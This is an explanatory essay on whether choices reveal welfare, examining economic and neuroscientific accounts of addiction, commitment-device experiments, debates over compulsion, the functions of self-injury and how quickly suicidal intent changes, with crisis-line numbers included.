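O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that, in realistic conditions, present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of it. They accept Becker and Murphy's point that a divorce or a bereavement can set off an addiction, but calculate that a person without present bias would lose no more from such an addiction than from abstaining through the bad period. Someone fully aware of their present bias would lose at most 1/β times as much, but someone unaware of it could lose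 many times more by failing to quit once the bad period was over.

Calling these losses "harm" requires a standard of welfare. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the person's long-run preferences, with β set to 1, because they regard the pull of immediate gratification as an error. A defender of the ten o'clock whisky could reject this normative assumption, but some of their cases don't depend on it. Someone who wanted at the outset never to use, but uses for life, would have been better off always abstaining, judged by their preferences at every date, including the dates on which they used.

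### Similar data, different taxes

Present-biased people can still look ahead, which makes present bias hard to detect from prices. Gruber and Kőszegi's *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) tested whether smokers look ahead by studying the months between when US states passed cigarette tax increases and when the increases took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months because people stocked up. In California, where the tax was due to rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January 1989, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6.

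Sales were therefore a poor guide to smoking, so Gruber and Kőszegi used birth records, which included how much each mother smoked. The typical state had over 5,000 births a month. The mothers smoked less once their state had passed a tax increase, even before the price changed. Women who smoke late in pregnancy are not typical smokers, but the result is hard to explain if smokers ignore the future.

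Smokers cut back when a tax rise is announced, before it takes effect, but this doesn't show that they carry out their plans. Gruber and Kőszegi's model, which adds present bias to Becker and Murphy's, predicts the same response. In principle the two models predict different responses depending on how far off the price rise is, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell the models apart.

O'Donoghue and Rabin see a hint of naivety in older estimates of how smokers respond to prices. By their admittedly crude calculation, a smoker who plans over a lifetime and has a yearly discount factor of 0.95 should respond about 20 times as strongly to a permanent price rise as to a temporary one. Becker, Grossman and Murphy published estimates in 1994 of only 1.2 to 1.4 times. A naive smoker who always intends to quit soon would consider only near-future prices, and so would respond about equally to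 both kinds of price rise.

The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others, which a widely cited estimate put at 33 cents a pack, excluding second-hand smoke. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also correct for the harm they do to themselves against their own long-run wishes. Gruber and Kőszegi measured that harm by early death alone. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, a loss of $30.45 a pack at standard valuations of life. With a mild present bias (a β of 0.9 over a month), the extra tax came to between $0.33 and $2.89 a pack, depending on how persistent the habit is. Gruber and Kőszegi ruled out the lowest figure because of how quickly smoking settled after past tax changes, and put the extra tax at a dollar a pack or more, when the average tax was 65 cents.

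Similar data on smoking can support opposite conclusions about whether smokers are choosing well. Gruber and Kőszegi judge a present-biased smoker's welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, but they also show that a small tax would make the smoker better off by the preferences they hold at every date. The smoker loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today and gains from smoking less on all later dates.

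### Deposits, sobriety pay and phone limits

Commitment is a more direct test. Gruber and Kőszegi distinguish aids to quitting, which make it easier not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make smoking worse. Participants in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked over a daily limit. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model might buy nicotine gum but would not use a self-control device like this.

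Some everyday habits look like commitment. Harris, Gerstenblüth and Triunfo (2018), in *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man*, cite the economist Richard Thaler's observation that many smokers ration themselves by buying single packs instead of cartons, which are cheaper per pack. But smokers who are short of cash would also buy single packs, so isolating the motive requires an experiment.

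In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account. Clients deposited money for six months, with no interest and no withdrawals, and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise, all of it went to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) accepted. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

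Six months after the accounts closed, the bank gave everyone it could reach a surprise test, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including the large majority who had turned it down, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%. That is a large effect for an offer so few people took, but it may not all be due to the deposits, because bank staff also visited most clients every week to collect money. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* says the visits' contribution is unknown. Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

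A smoker who signs such a contract can hope to lose nothing. In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) offered 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, a commitment that was certain to cost them money. The drivers typically had at least three drinks a day. For three weeks they visited an office each evening and took a breath test. Some of them chose how they would be paid for the following week. They could take sobriety pay, which was 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they had been drinking, or a flat sum regardless of the result.

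About half the drivers chose sobriety pay over a flat 120 rupees, although it could never earn them more. About a third chose it over a flat 150, giving up at least 30 rupees a day, about a tenth of a day's earnings. A rational drinker in Becker and Murphy's sense would have taken the 150. Some drivers may have wanted to please the researchers, but demand for sobriety pay did not fall over three rounds of choices. It probably would have fallen if drivers had come to regret the expense.

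Sobriety incentives made drivers 13 percentage points more likely to arrive at the office sober. Their total drinking hardly changed, because they mostly waited until after the visit to drink. But they saved over 50% more money at the office than drivers who received similar pay whether or not they were sober. Drivers with less alcohol in their blood when they chose were more likely to want sobriety pay. Drinking may have changed what they wanted, or the scheme may only have suited men who found it easier to arrive sober.

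Commitment was far more popular in an experiment where it cost nothing and was easy to adjust. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 trial with about 2,000 American adults, in which an app let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on social media and similar apps. New limits took effect the next day, so people could not raise them on impulse. In this group, 89% used the feature without being paid to, and time spent on the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

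Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and self-control to these results and estimate that people would use social media 31% less without self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The limits would probably have had less effect if the surveys had not guided people through setting them. Allcott and colleagues do not conclude that social media harms its users overall, because people can use something more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

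### How far to trust a commitment

Low take-up does not show that people are content with their choices, since a naive person sees no need for commitment. Many smokers seem to be naive. Gruber and Kőszegi cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who had not expected to.

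For *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (2019), Chaloupka, Levy and White asked 397 adult American smokers how much they would value a future reward for not smoking. They later observed whether the smokers abstained when a reward was available, checking a random sample with saliva tests. The smokers expected to abstain more than twice as often as they did. Their average β was 0.67, but they behaved as if they believed it was 0.85, so they were aware of their present bias but underestimated it. *Digital Addiction* (2021), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, also found that phone users were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

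Chaloupka and colleagues estimate that continuing to smoke costs these smokers $414 a week, judged by the long-run preferences they would have without present bias or addiction. The numbers come from the smokers' choices, but treating those preferences as the smokers' own is a normative assumption.

High take-up can mislead too. In an experiment Schilbach lists, 59% of American students accepted a commitment when it was free and 9% when it cost 25 cents. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts to go to the gym more often, and many accepted and exercised more. But about half of those who accepted also accepted a contract to go less often. It is hard to see what self-control problem would make someone want both. The researchers also found that take-up was only weakly related to how inconsistent people were over time, and that making people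 more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand. They estimate that the contracts left people worse off on balance.

The Chennai drivers are more convincing evidence of a wish to be stopped than people who sign a free contract, because they had already tried sobriety pay and gave up money for it week after week. But even a sincere commitment can fail. Two thirds of the Philippine smokers who opened an account failed to quit. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings scheme in which people designed their own plans and penalties, and 55% of them defaulted and lost money. So planning a choice in advance does not make it reliable, and whether an earlier self has any right to bind a later one is a separate question.

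### Gul and Pesendorfer's reply

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that someone can pay for commitment without changing their mind. In a presentation of the Philippine trial, Giné and colleagues list this model of temptation and hyperbolic discounting among the theories that predict a demand for commitment. Take-up of a commitment offer therefore cannot show on its own that people's preferences reverse.

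In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, people have preferences over menus, meaning sets of options, as well as over the options themselves. Each option has a value u, which is how good it would be if it were the only one available, and a pull v, which is how tempting it is. Faced with a menu, a person picks the option with the highest u + v. The menu as a whole is worth

(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu)

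The second term is the effort a person spends resisting temptation when they pick anything but the most tempting option. Suppose soda has a value of 5 and a temptation of 0, and whisky has a value of 1 and a temptation of either 3 or 6.

| Pull of whisky | Soda only | Whisky only | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 (drinks soda) |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 (drinks whisky) |

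If the whisky's pull is 3, the person drinks soda even with whisky in the house, but would give up to 3 units to have the whisky gone. If the pull is 6, they drink the whisky, and would give up 4 units to be rid of it. In both cases their ranking of the menus is complete, transitive and the same in the morning as at night. A defender of revealed preference can therefore treat the choice of sobriety pay in Chennai as another consistent purchase.

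Gul and Pesendorfer's model is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it concedes much of the point about welfare. It allows an extra option to make a person worse off, which the standard theory rules out because the person can always ignore the option. Once whisky is available, drinking it is the best the person can do, yet they would have been better off if it had not been available. An economist could not learn this from a record of whisky purchases, and would need to see the person choose between menus with and without whisky.

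The soda drinker also suggests a test of Gul and Pesendorfer's model. A sophisticated present-biased person who expects to resist temptation has no reason to pay for commitment, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's model they might pay to avoid the effort of resisting. In a 2018 experiment, Severine Toussaert gave American students a tedious task during which they could be tempted to read a story. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available even though they expected to resist it, and nearly all of those who then faced it did resist. Temptation therefore seems to be a burden even when people resist it, at least for a mild temptation in a laboratory.

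The model does less well with people who misjudge themselves, because it assumes they know how strongly each option will tempt them and what they will pick. Uncertainty about the strength of a craving could explain why some of the Philippine smokers lost their deposits, but it would lead people to underestimate themselves as often as they overestimated. The smokers in Chaloupka and colleagues' study were wrong mostly in one direction. A smoker who wrongly expects to abstain may turn down a commitment that would have helped, and an observer could mistake that refusal for a preference for keeping cigarettes available.

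## Whether addictive use is chosen, compelled or mistaken

In the models of present bias and temptation, a person who uses a drug still does what looks best to them at that moment. But Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, point out that addicted people sometimes call their use a mistake while they are still using, which those models cannot explain. They quote an account of a man who rushed out of his house to find heroin, knowing as he went that it would be disastrous for him.

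If a man buys heroin because he has made a mistake, his purchase is weak evidence of what he wanted. If something compelled him to buy it, the purchase is no evidence at all. If he chose it, perhaps to escape distress, the purchase reveals a preference, but not necessarily for a life with heroin in it.

### A mistake set off by cues

Bernheim and Rangel built their 2004 model on the premises that addicted people frequently use by mistake, that experience with a drug makes them sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that they understand this weakness and try to manage it. Bernheim and Rangel call use a mistake when it departs from what the person prefers at that moment, whether or not the person regrets it later.

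*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes the model in words. In each period, a person chooses an activity, such as going to a bar, staying at home or entering rehabilitation. They may then meet cues that put them in a hot state, in which they use the drug regardless of their preferences. Otherwise they are in a cold state and do what they prefer, taking into account that using now makes hot states more likely later. They discount the future at a fixed rate, so they have no present bias.

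Suppose a party is worth 10 to someone, an evening at home is worth 7, and using the drug in a hot state is worth −20. For a new user, the chance of a hot state might be 5% at the party and zero at home. The party is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9, so they go. After a year of heavy use the chances might be 40% and 10%, which makes the party worth 2 and home worth 5, so they stay in. If the chances reach 60% and 30%, the party is worth −2 and home is worth 1. A stay in a clinic that is worth only 2, but rules out using, is now the best choice. The person's tastes are the same throughout, but an economist who inferred them from purchases alone would conclude that the person had stopped liking parties and started liking the drug.

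The model helps explain some puzzling behaviour. People in recovery avoid the places where they used to drink. Some enter locked clinics because they expect to crave the drug and want to control how they respond. Others take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. Present bias or temptation could also explain these commitments. Those models less easily explain why people who have been sober for years still go to Alcoholics Anonymous, where they learn nothing new about alcohol. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the meetings help by directing attention.

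Cues could also explain the timing of relapse. In 2000, 70% of smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months. People often relapse after withdrawal has faded and the worst of quitting is over. Becker and Murphy blamed stress for soldiers' heroin use in Vietnam. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that veterans relapsed less than other young men because they met fewer familiar cues at home. The soldiers left the stress and the cues behind at the same time, so their recovery fits either explanation.

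If the model is right, an observer should read preferences from choices in the cold state and disregard those in the hot state. But a receipt does not record which state the buyer was in. Nor can the observer discard every drug purchase, because Bernheim and Rangel hold that addicted people sometimes use rationally. (Their later work on welfare asks when an observer may set a choice aside.)

### Wanting and liking

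To justify the word "mistake", Bernheim and Rangel need evidence, beyond a bad outcome, that a decision went wrong. They look for it in the dopamine system, which helps animals learn what to pursue. In experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and others, mostly on monkeys, dopamine cells at first fired when the animal received a reward. After training, they fired at the cue before the reward instead of at the reward itself, and fired more for larger rewards. If the reward then grew, they fired at both the cue and the reward until the animal had learned the new size.

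Bernheim and Rangel treat the response to a cue as a forecast of pleasure. With food, experience keeps the forecast roughly accurate. Addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so the forecast rises out of proportion to the pleasure that follows. The person can override the resulting impulse by thinking about the consequences, but cannot consciously correct the forecast.

Much of the evidence comes from Robinson and Berridge, two psychologists who proposed in 1993 that addiction increases wanting without increasing liking. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the work since then. They measured liking in rats by facial expression, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or pursued any other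 reward voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it.

In human studies too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, some of which lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. A few patients take far more than the prescribed dose of another dopamine medicine, L-Dopa, without liking it more than other patients do.

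One experiment is especially awkward for revealed preference. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were sampling them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. If choice defines preference, they preferred the cocaine, even though they did not know it and got no pleasure from it that they could detect.

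Rats can pursue something that hurts them. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in motivation, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

That is an extreme case, and most addicted people probably still enjoy their drug. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking stayed high and steady. Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking. The role of cues is also less certain than they suggest. They cite a meta-analysis in which stronger craving and responses to cues more than doubled the odds of later use. But *Addiction is driven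 by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) notes that reactions to drug cues do not reliably track how severely dependent people are.

Treating the gap between wanting and liking as an error also requires a normative assumption. People want children, or a marathon medal, out of proportion to the pleasure these bring, and few would call that an error. Addictive wanting looks like one partly because so many people with an addiction wish to be rid of it.

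### Disease, habit and compulsion

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, quotes and rejects the definition of addiction as "a chronic, relapsing brain disease, involving compulsive drug use". Supporters of this definition point out that drugs change the brain, that alcoholism is partly heritable and that addicted people persist despite great harm. Heyman replies that every behaviour has a basis in the brain, including voluntary behaviour. Heritability does not show compulsion either, since identical twins resemble each other in religion and politics more than other twins do, even when they grow up apart, and their political choices are still considered voluntary.

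The brain evidence is ambiguous too. Some scans of addicted people show fewer dopamine receptors of one type, and supporters of the disease account take this shortage as a cause of addiction. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy use may itself reduce the receptors and that some studies find no reduction.

Other researchers trace compulsion to habit. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* defines a habit as behaviour that continues when the person no longer desires the outcome. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. When someone lights a cigarette out of habit, the act is no evidence of what they currently want.

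Researchers test for habit by making a reward less attractive and checking whether the animal still works for it. In four studies, rats learned one response for a drug and another for food. After the experimenters spoiled each reward, for example by pairing it with sickness, the rats worked less for the food but just as hard for the drug. Hogarth doubts that such habits explain much human addiction. Rats mostly form them when they have only one lever to press, and they stop working for the spoiled drug as soon as they receive it again. People have many options, and they usually get the drug they seek.

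Hogarth counted 11 tests of this kind in people, and eight went against the habit theory. In the other three, the participants who seemed to act from habit had also failed to learn which response earned which reward, so they may not have been paying attention. Buying illegal drugs also takes more ingenuity than a habit allows, since the buyer has to raise money, find a seller and negotiate.

Compulsion might instead mean that people ignore what they give up. *Alcohol use disorder symptoms are associated with greater relative value ascribed to alcohol* (Hogarth and Hardy, 2018) describes an experiment in which 127 student drinkers chose 90 times between points towards beer and points towards chocolate. The students chose beer 18% of the time when it was worth two points fewer than chocolate, and 55% when it was worth two more. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose beer more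 often overall, but they responded to the number of points just as much as the others did. This suggests that they valued beer more highly but still took account of what they gave up for it. However, only 11 of the students were possibly dependent, and missing a few chocolate points is a trivial loss compared with losing a job.

Robinson and Berridge defend a weaker kind of compulsion than Aristotle's example of someone carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens. Few researchers now think addiction is like that. Robinson and Berridge compare it to starvation, which makes food nearly irresistible without taking away the ability to refuse a meal. An addicted person may resist many times and still eventually fail. For example, someone who has five urges a day and resists each with 99% probability has a 22% chance (0.99^150) of getting through a 30-day month without using,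 assuming the urges are independent. Inferring this person's preferences from each decision would therefore give a very different result from inferring them from each month's outcome.

### Most people stop

Heyman's main evidence for choice is how many people quit. In a survey of more than 42,000 Americans, interviewers identified those who had ever been dependent on a drug and asked when the dependence began and ended. Each year, about the same proportion of those still dependent stopped, however long they had been dependent. So if half stop within h years, the share still dependent after t years is 2^(−t/h). The last two columns below follow from this formula.

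| Drug | Time for half to stop | Share stopping each year | Still dependent after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16% | 18% |
| Marijuana | 6 years | 11% | 31% |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4% | 65% |

Only 16% of those who were dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups, so most people who quit probably did so without professional help. Heyman thinks doctors came to see addiction as chronic because, until the mid-1970s, nearly all research followed patients in treatment, who often had long arrest records and little employment. The survey may have missed people who had died or whom interviewers could not find, but he thinks they were too few to change the trend.

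These figures are compatible with the failed attempts that Bernheim and Rangel emphasise. If 4.7% of smokers stopped for good each year, almost every attempt would fail, but half of smokers would still have quit within 15 years. However, *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* observes that Bernheim and Rangel's model does not explicitly consider natural recovery.

People tend to quit because of money, the law or their families' respect, and Heyman takes this as a sign that quitting is a decision. He contrasts addiction with Alzheimer's disease and cancer, where such concerns do not bring recovery. This is good evidence against the claim that addicted people cannot stop. It is weaker evidence about whether any particular dose was chosen, because a person may use by mistake for years and then decide to quit when calm. Some factors associated with quitting, such as a higher income and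 the absence of other psychiatric illness, may make quitting easier rather than more worthwhile.

Heyman describes addiction as neither compulsive nor rational, because people can choose the best option each day and still end up with the worst life. Suppose a day of work is worth 10 and a day of drug use is worth 12, but each day of use in the past ten lowers the value of both by 1. On any given day, the drug is therefore worth 2 more than work. But someone who uses every day ends up with 2 a day, while someone who always works gets 10. A person who thinks only about today will keep choosing the drug. They may stop when a child or a court case makes them consider the longer run. So even the leading argument that addiction is a choice gives little support to the claim that satisfying revealed preferences makes people better off.

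### Rats with something else to drink

In early experiments, rats with free access to cocaine ignored food and took the drug until they died. Bernheim and Rangel cite this to show what happens when an animal cannot override its brain's forecast of pleasure. But when rats have to choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, only about 15% prefer the cocaine, however much they have taken before, according to *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013).

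With heroin, however, the share of rats that preferred the drug to sweet water rose from 11% to 51% among those with the heaviest past use, after several weeks of access for six to nine hours a day. The preference outlasted acute withdrawal. Heyman uses the cocaine results to argue that changes in the brain do not prevent quitting, but the heroin results suggest that this does not hold equally for every drug. They fit Becker and Murphy's assumption that past use makes the next dose more valuable. They fit equally well with the idea that wanting had grown out of proportion to liking, because the experiment measured only what the rats chose.

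### Using to feel less bad

Hogarth argues that addicted people use drugs because they expect the drugs to be worth it, especially when they feel bad. In one experiment he reviews, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and for food, then smoked as much as they wanted. The researchers then put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one. Smokers in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, but those whose mood had worsened chose it more, even though they had just smoked. The smokers got no feedback on these choices, so they must have been acting on what they expected a cigarette to do for them.

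The philosopher Hanna Pickard similarly argues that people with chronic addictions use drugs for a purpose, often to relieve the distress of other psychiatric problems. Hogarth lists 29 studies in which drinking or using drugs to cope helps explain the link between such problems and dependence. Most measured everything at one time, so they cannot show which came first. Many experiments have found that a bad mood increases the desire for alcohol no more in dependent drinkers than in others. The increase occurs mainly in people who have psychiatric symptoms or say they drink to cope.

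Where this account holds, drug use reveals a preference for relief, given the other ways of getting relief that the person knows about and can afford. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that many drinkers who refuse help expect to lose alcohol and get nothing in return. He thinks many of them would gladly accept a healthier way of coping that worked as well. An observer who recorded only that they drank and refused help would conclude that they preferred drinking to recovery.

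### The gun to the head

In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) argues that alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol, not a constraint. A constraint such as flu reduces what a person can do, whereas he thinks alcoholism leaves a person's abilities intact. He proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to tell the two apart. A paralysed man can't walk even under threat, so his paralysis is a constraint. But if a threat would make someone stop drinking, Caplan concludes that they could have stopped all along and preferred not to.

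Caplan points out that milder incentives also work. Buyers of hard drugs respond to price, as the patients in Petry and Bickel's purchase tasks did. In contingency management, clinics pay people for abstinence, usually verified by urine or breath tests, and Caplan cites a review for his claim that a high percentage of heavy users will stop abruptly for a moderate payment. He dismisses users' regret on the grounds that expressing it is a good way to avoid blame.

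Alexander replies with the example of a man who drinks for years, stops, and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After one terrible day he binges, and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. If he were only pretending to regret drinking, the pretence would be absurdly elaborate for a single night's drinking. Alexander also asks why Caplan calls a week of exhaustion a constraint when flu causes it but a preference when depression does. In Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that physical illness often changes preferences as well as abilities.

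Caplan had already refined the test on Econlib (2019) to consider how quickly someone can respond to pressure. A diabetic under pressure can lose weight and recover over time, but a drinker can stop drinking at once, which Caplan takes to show that drinking is a choice. Alexander has a counterexample to that too, which Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander and others on mental illness* (2020) quotes. He says he could probably stop himself coughing during a chest infection if he had a gun to his head. Coughing would then respond to the threat immediately, but few people would say that someone with bronchitis has a strong taste for coughing.

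The test rules out Aristotle's kind of compulsion, but it cannot decide between the remaining accounts. A gun is a powerful reason to stop, and it also seizes a person's attention, so Bernheim and Rangel could expect it to help someone override a craving. Robinson and Berridge also allow that compulsive wanting responds to threats and rewards. And an error does not become a preference because the person could have avoided it under pressure. A proofreader who would catch every misprint for £1,000 a page has at most revealed a preference for less effort, not for misprints.

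Some of Schilbach's rickshaw drivers gave up money so that they would be paid for abstinence. This is a further difficulty for Caplan, because it would be odd if they simply had a strong preference for alcohol. Caplan concedes that models with conflicting selves might suit a moderate user who wants to quit, and confines his claim to people who only want to be left alone with their habit. As Alexander says, that excludes most people with substance problems, who want to be rid of at least the worst of those problems.

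### Where the dispute stands

Bickel, Mellis and colleagues compared seven theories in *21st century neurobehavioral theories of decision making in addiction*, a review published online in 2017. They concluded that the field had not yet settled on a shared framework, and it still has not. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Andreas Heinz and colleagues question the sharp division between habits and goal-directed choices because the brain areas involved overlap. They accept that addicted people have habits but doubt that compulsion arises when habits take over from goals.

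In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) objects to work that stresses how addiction differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder and leaves out what the two have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. The disagreement is now mostly about how to define compulsion and what produces it, and few people defend the claim that addicted people have no control at all.

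Different accounts may also be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. Hogarth accepts that several mechanisms could operate at once and vary with the drug and the person, and says researchers have no adequate way to isolate the contribution of each. If researchers cannot do this in a laboratory, an observer with only a record of purchases is very unlikely to be able to tell whether a purchase was a mistake or an attempt to find relief.

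## What self-harm and suicidal crises show about wanting

When someone buys heroin, an observer can suppose that they wanted its effects and put up with the damage. Self-harm is a different test of revealed preference because the damage seems to be the aim. Taken literally, revealed preference implies that a person who hurt themselves when they could have stayed unhurt preferred to be hurt, and the welfare claim implies that the injury made them better off. Hardly anyone believes this, but to reject it we need to know what the person did want.

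Most of the evidence concerns non-suicidal self-injury, which means deliberately damaging one's own body without intending to die. Suicidal crises also raise the question of how long a wish has to last before it counts as a preference.

### The reasons people give

In 2004 the psychologists Matthew Nock and Mitchell Prinstein proposed that self-injury has four functions, meaning consequences that keep the behaviour going. As *Nonsuicidal Self-injury* explains, their model classifies these consequences by whether they occur within the person or between people, and by whether they add something welcome or remove something unwelcome. The examples here are based on *Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescence*.

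| | Adds something welcome | Removes something unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Within the person | Feeling alive | Less anger or tension |
| Between people | Getting a message across to others | An end to an argument |

Later studies have not always found four distinct groups of functions. Klonsky, Glenn and colleagues (2015), in *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury*, gave questionnaires to two samples of 946 and 211 patients and favoured a simpler division into functions within the person and functions between people.

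Taylor, Jomar and colleagues pooled 46 studies in *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury* (2018). Results varied widely between studies, so the researchers recommend ranges rather than single figures. Many people gave several reasons for injuring themselves. Between 63% and 78% said they did it to manage their emotions, most often to escape a bad feeling. Between 41% and 62% said they were punishing themselves, and between 32% and 56% gave a reason involving other people, such as showing how distressed they were.

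None of these reasons is a wish for the injury itself. But the researchers chose their categories in advance and left out rare answers, so they could have missed someone who had that wish. The figures also depended heavily on which questionnaire a study used.

Self-punishment comes closest to wanting harm for its own sake, since punishment is meant to harm. But it does not support the claim that satisfying people's preferences makes them well off. Suppose a person's only preference is to be badly off, because they think they deserve it. If the claim is true, satisfying this preference makes the person well off, so it is not satisfied. Leaving it unsatisfied makes them badly off, which satisfies it. Real people have other preferences too, but a theory of welfare that contradicts itself in this simple case is not a reliable way to judge how well off they are.

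People may also misremember why they acted. Diary studies reduce this problem by asking participants how they feel several times a day. Brown, Dhingra and colleagues (2022) reviewed 19 such studies in *A systematic review of the relationship between momentary emotional states*. Negative feelings typically rose before self-injury and fell afterwards, while the results for positive feelings were mixed. The samples were often small, and some of the fall would probably have happened without the injury, because distress that has just peaked tends to ease anyway.

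*Developmental pathways of repetitive non-suicidal self-injury* describes a model in which relief plays a minor part in starting self-injury and a major part in maintaining it. If that model is right, an observer who knew why someone self-injures now might still be wrong about why they started.

### Mistaking the means for the end

The error in reading self-injury as a taste for injury is easiest to see in a milder case. A patient with toothache goes to the dentist to have a tooth drilled. Suppose the drilling is worth −4 to the patient and the relief from toothache is worth 9. They go because the total is above zero:

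u(drilling) + u(relief) = −4 + 9 = 5

An observer who doesn't know about the toothache leaves out the second term, the relief. They see the patient choose drilling over staying at home and conclude that u(drilling) is positive. Observing more visits will not correct the mistake, because every visit includes both the drilling and the relief. The patient's choices would also pass any test of consistency.

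Someone who likes drilling would turn down a painless treatment and would visit the dentist with healthy teeth, so the observer could discover the mistake by seeing that the patient, who wants relief, does neither. Likewise, if self-injury is a way to cope, it should become less common when people find other ways.

According to Taylor and colleagues, therapies such as dialectical behaviour therapy reduce self-injury largely by helping people tolerate and manage their emotions. This would be puzzling if patients had a taste for injury. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* describes a study of 78 adolescents who had recently left psychiatric hospital. When they found their ways of coping helpful, their suicidal urges were weaker the next day, even after accounting for how strong the urges had been. This is only a correlation, and adolescents may cope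 better when they are already recovering.

*Functions of nonsuicidal self-injurious behavior in Russian patients with suicidal ideation* reports that 76% of these patients said they injured themselves partly to resist suicide. Someone who recorded only the injury might see a step towards death when the patient was trying to stay alive, which can be a worse mistake than crediting the patient with a taste they don't have. But the method is dangerous. Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate that people who self-injure have about four times the odds of later suicidal behaviour. So even a correct account of what the person wanted does not show that they are better off for having injured themselves.

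An observer also cannot assume that everyone who self-harms wants relief. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* points out that the same act can serve any combination of functions, and that several established treatments require the clinician to find out which ones apply. Someone punishing themselves may need different help from someone trying to calm down.

### How quickly suicidal intent changes

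A person in a suicidal crisis may want to die, or may want unbearable pain to end and see no other way. (Anyone having such thoughts can talk to someone at any hour, for example by calling or texting 988 in the United States, or calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.) Researchers have learned much about how long these states last by surveying people repeatedly on their phones.

For *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over 42 days, participants rated their desire to die and their intent to act from 0 to 10 in 20,255 reports. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent passed faster than desire. Current intent helped predict later intent for only two to three hours, whereas current desire helped predict later desire for about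 20 hours. Of the participants, 74% most often rated their intent at zero.

How long a crisis seems to last depends on how often people are asked about it. Surveys spaced hours apart put the average period of severe desire at 9.5 hours. Adding surveys ten minutes apart reduced the estimate to 1.4 hours. Six of the 31 people who ever reported high intent did so only in the more frequent surveys. An observer who checks once a day could therefore miss a crisis entirely, or conclude that a crisis of an hour lasted all day.

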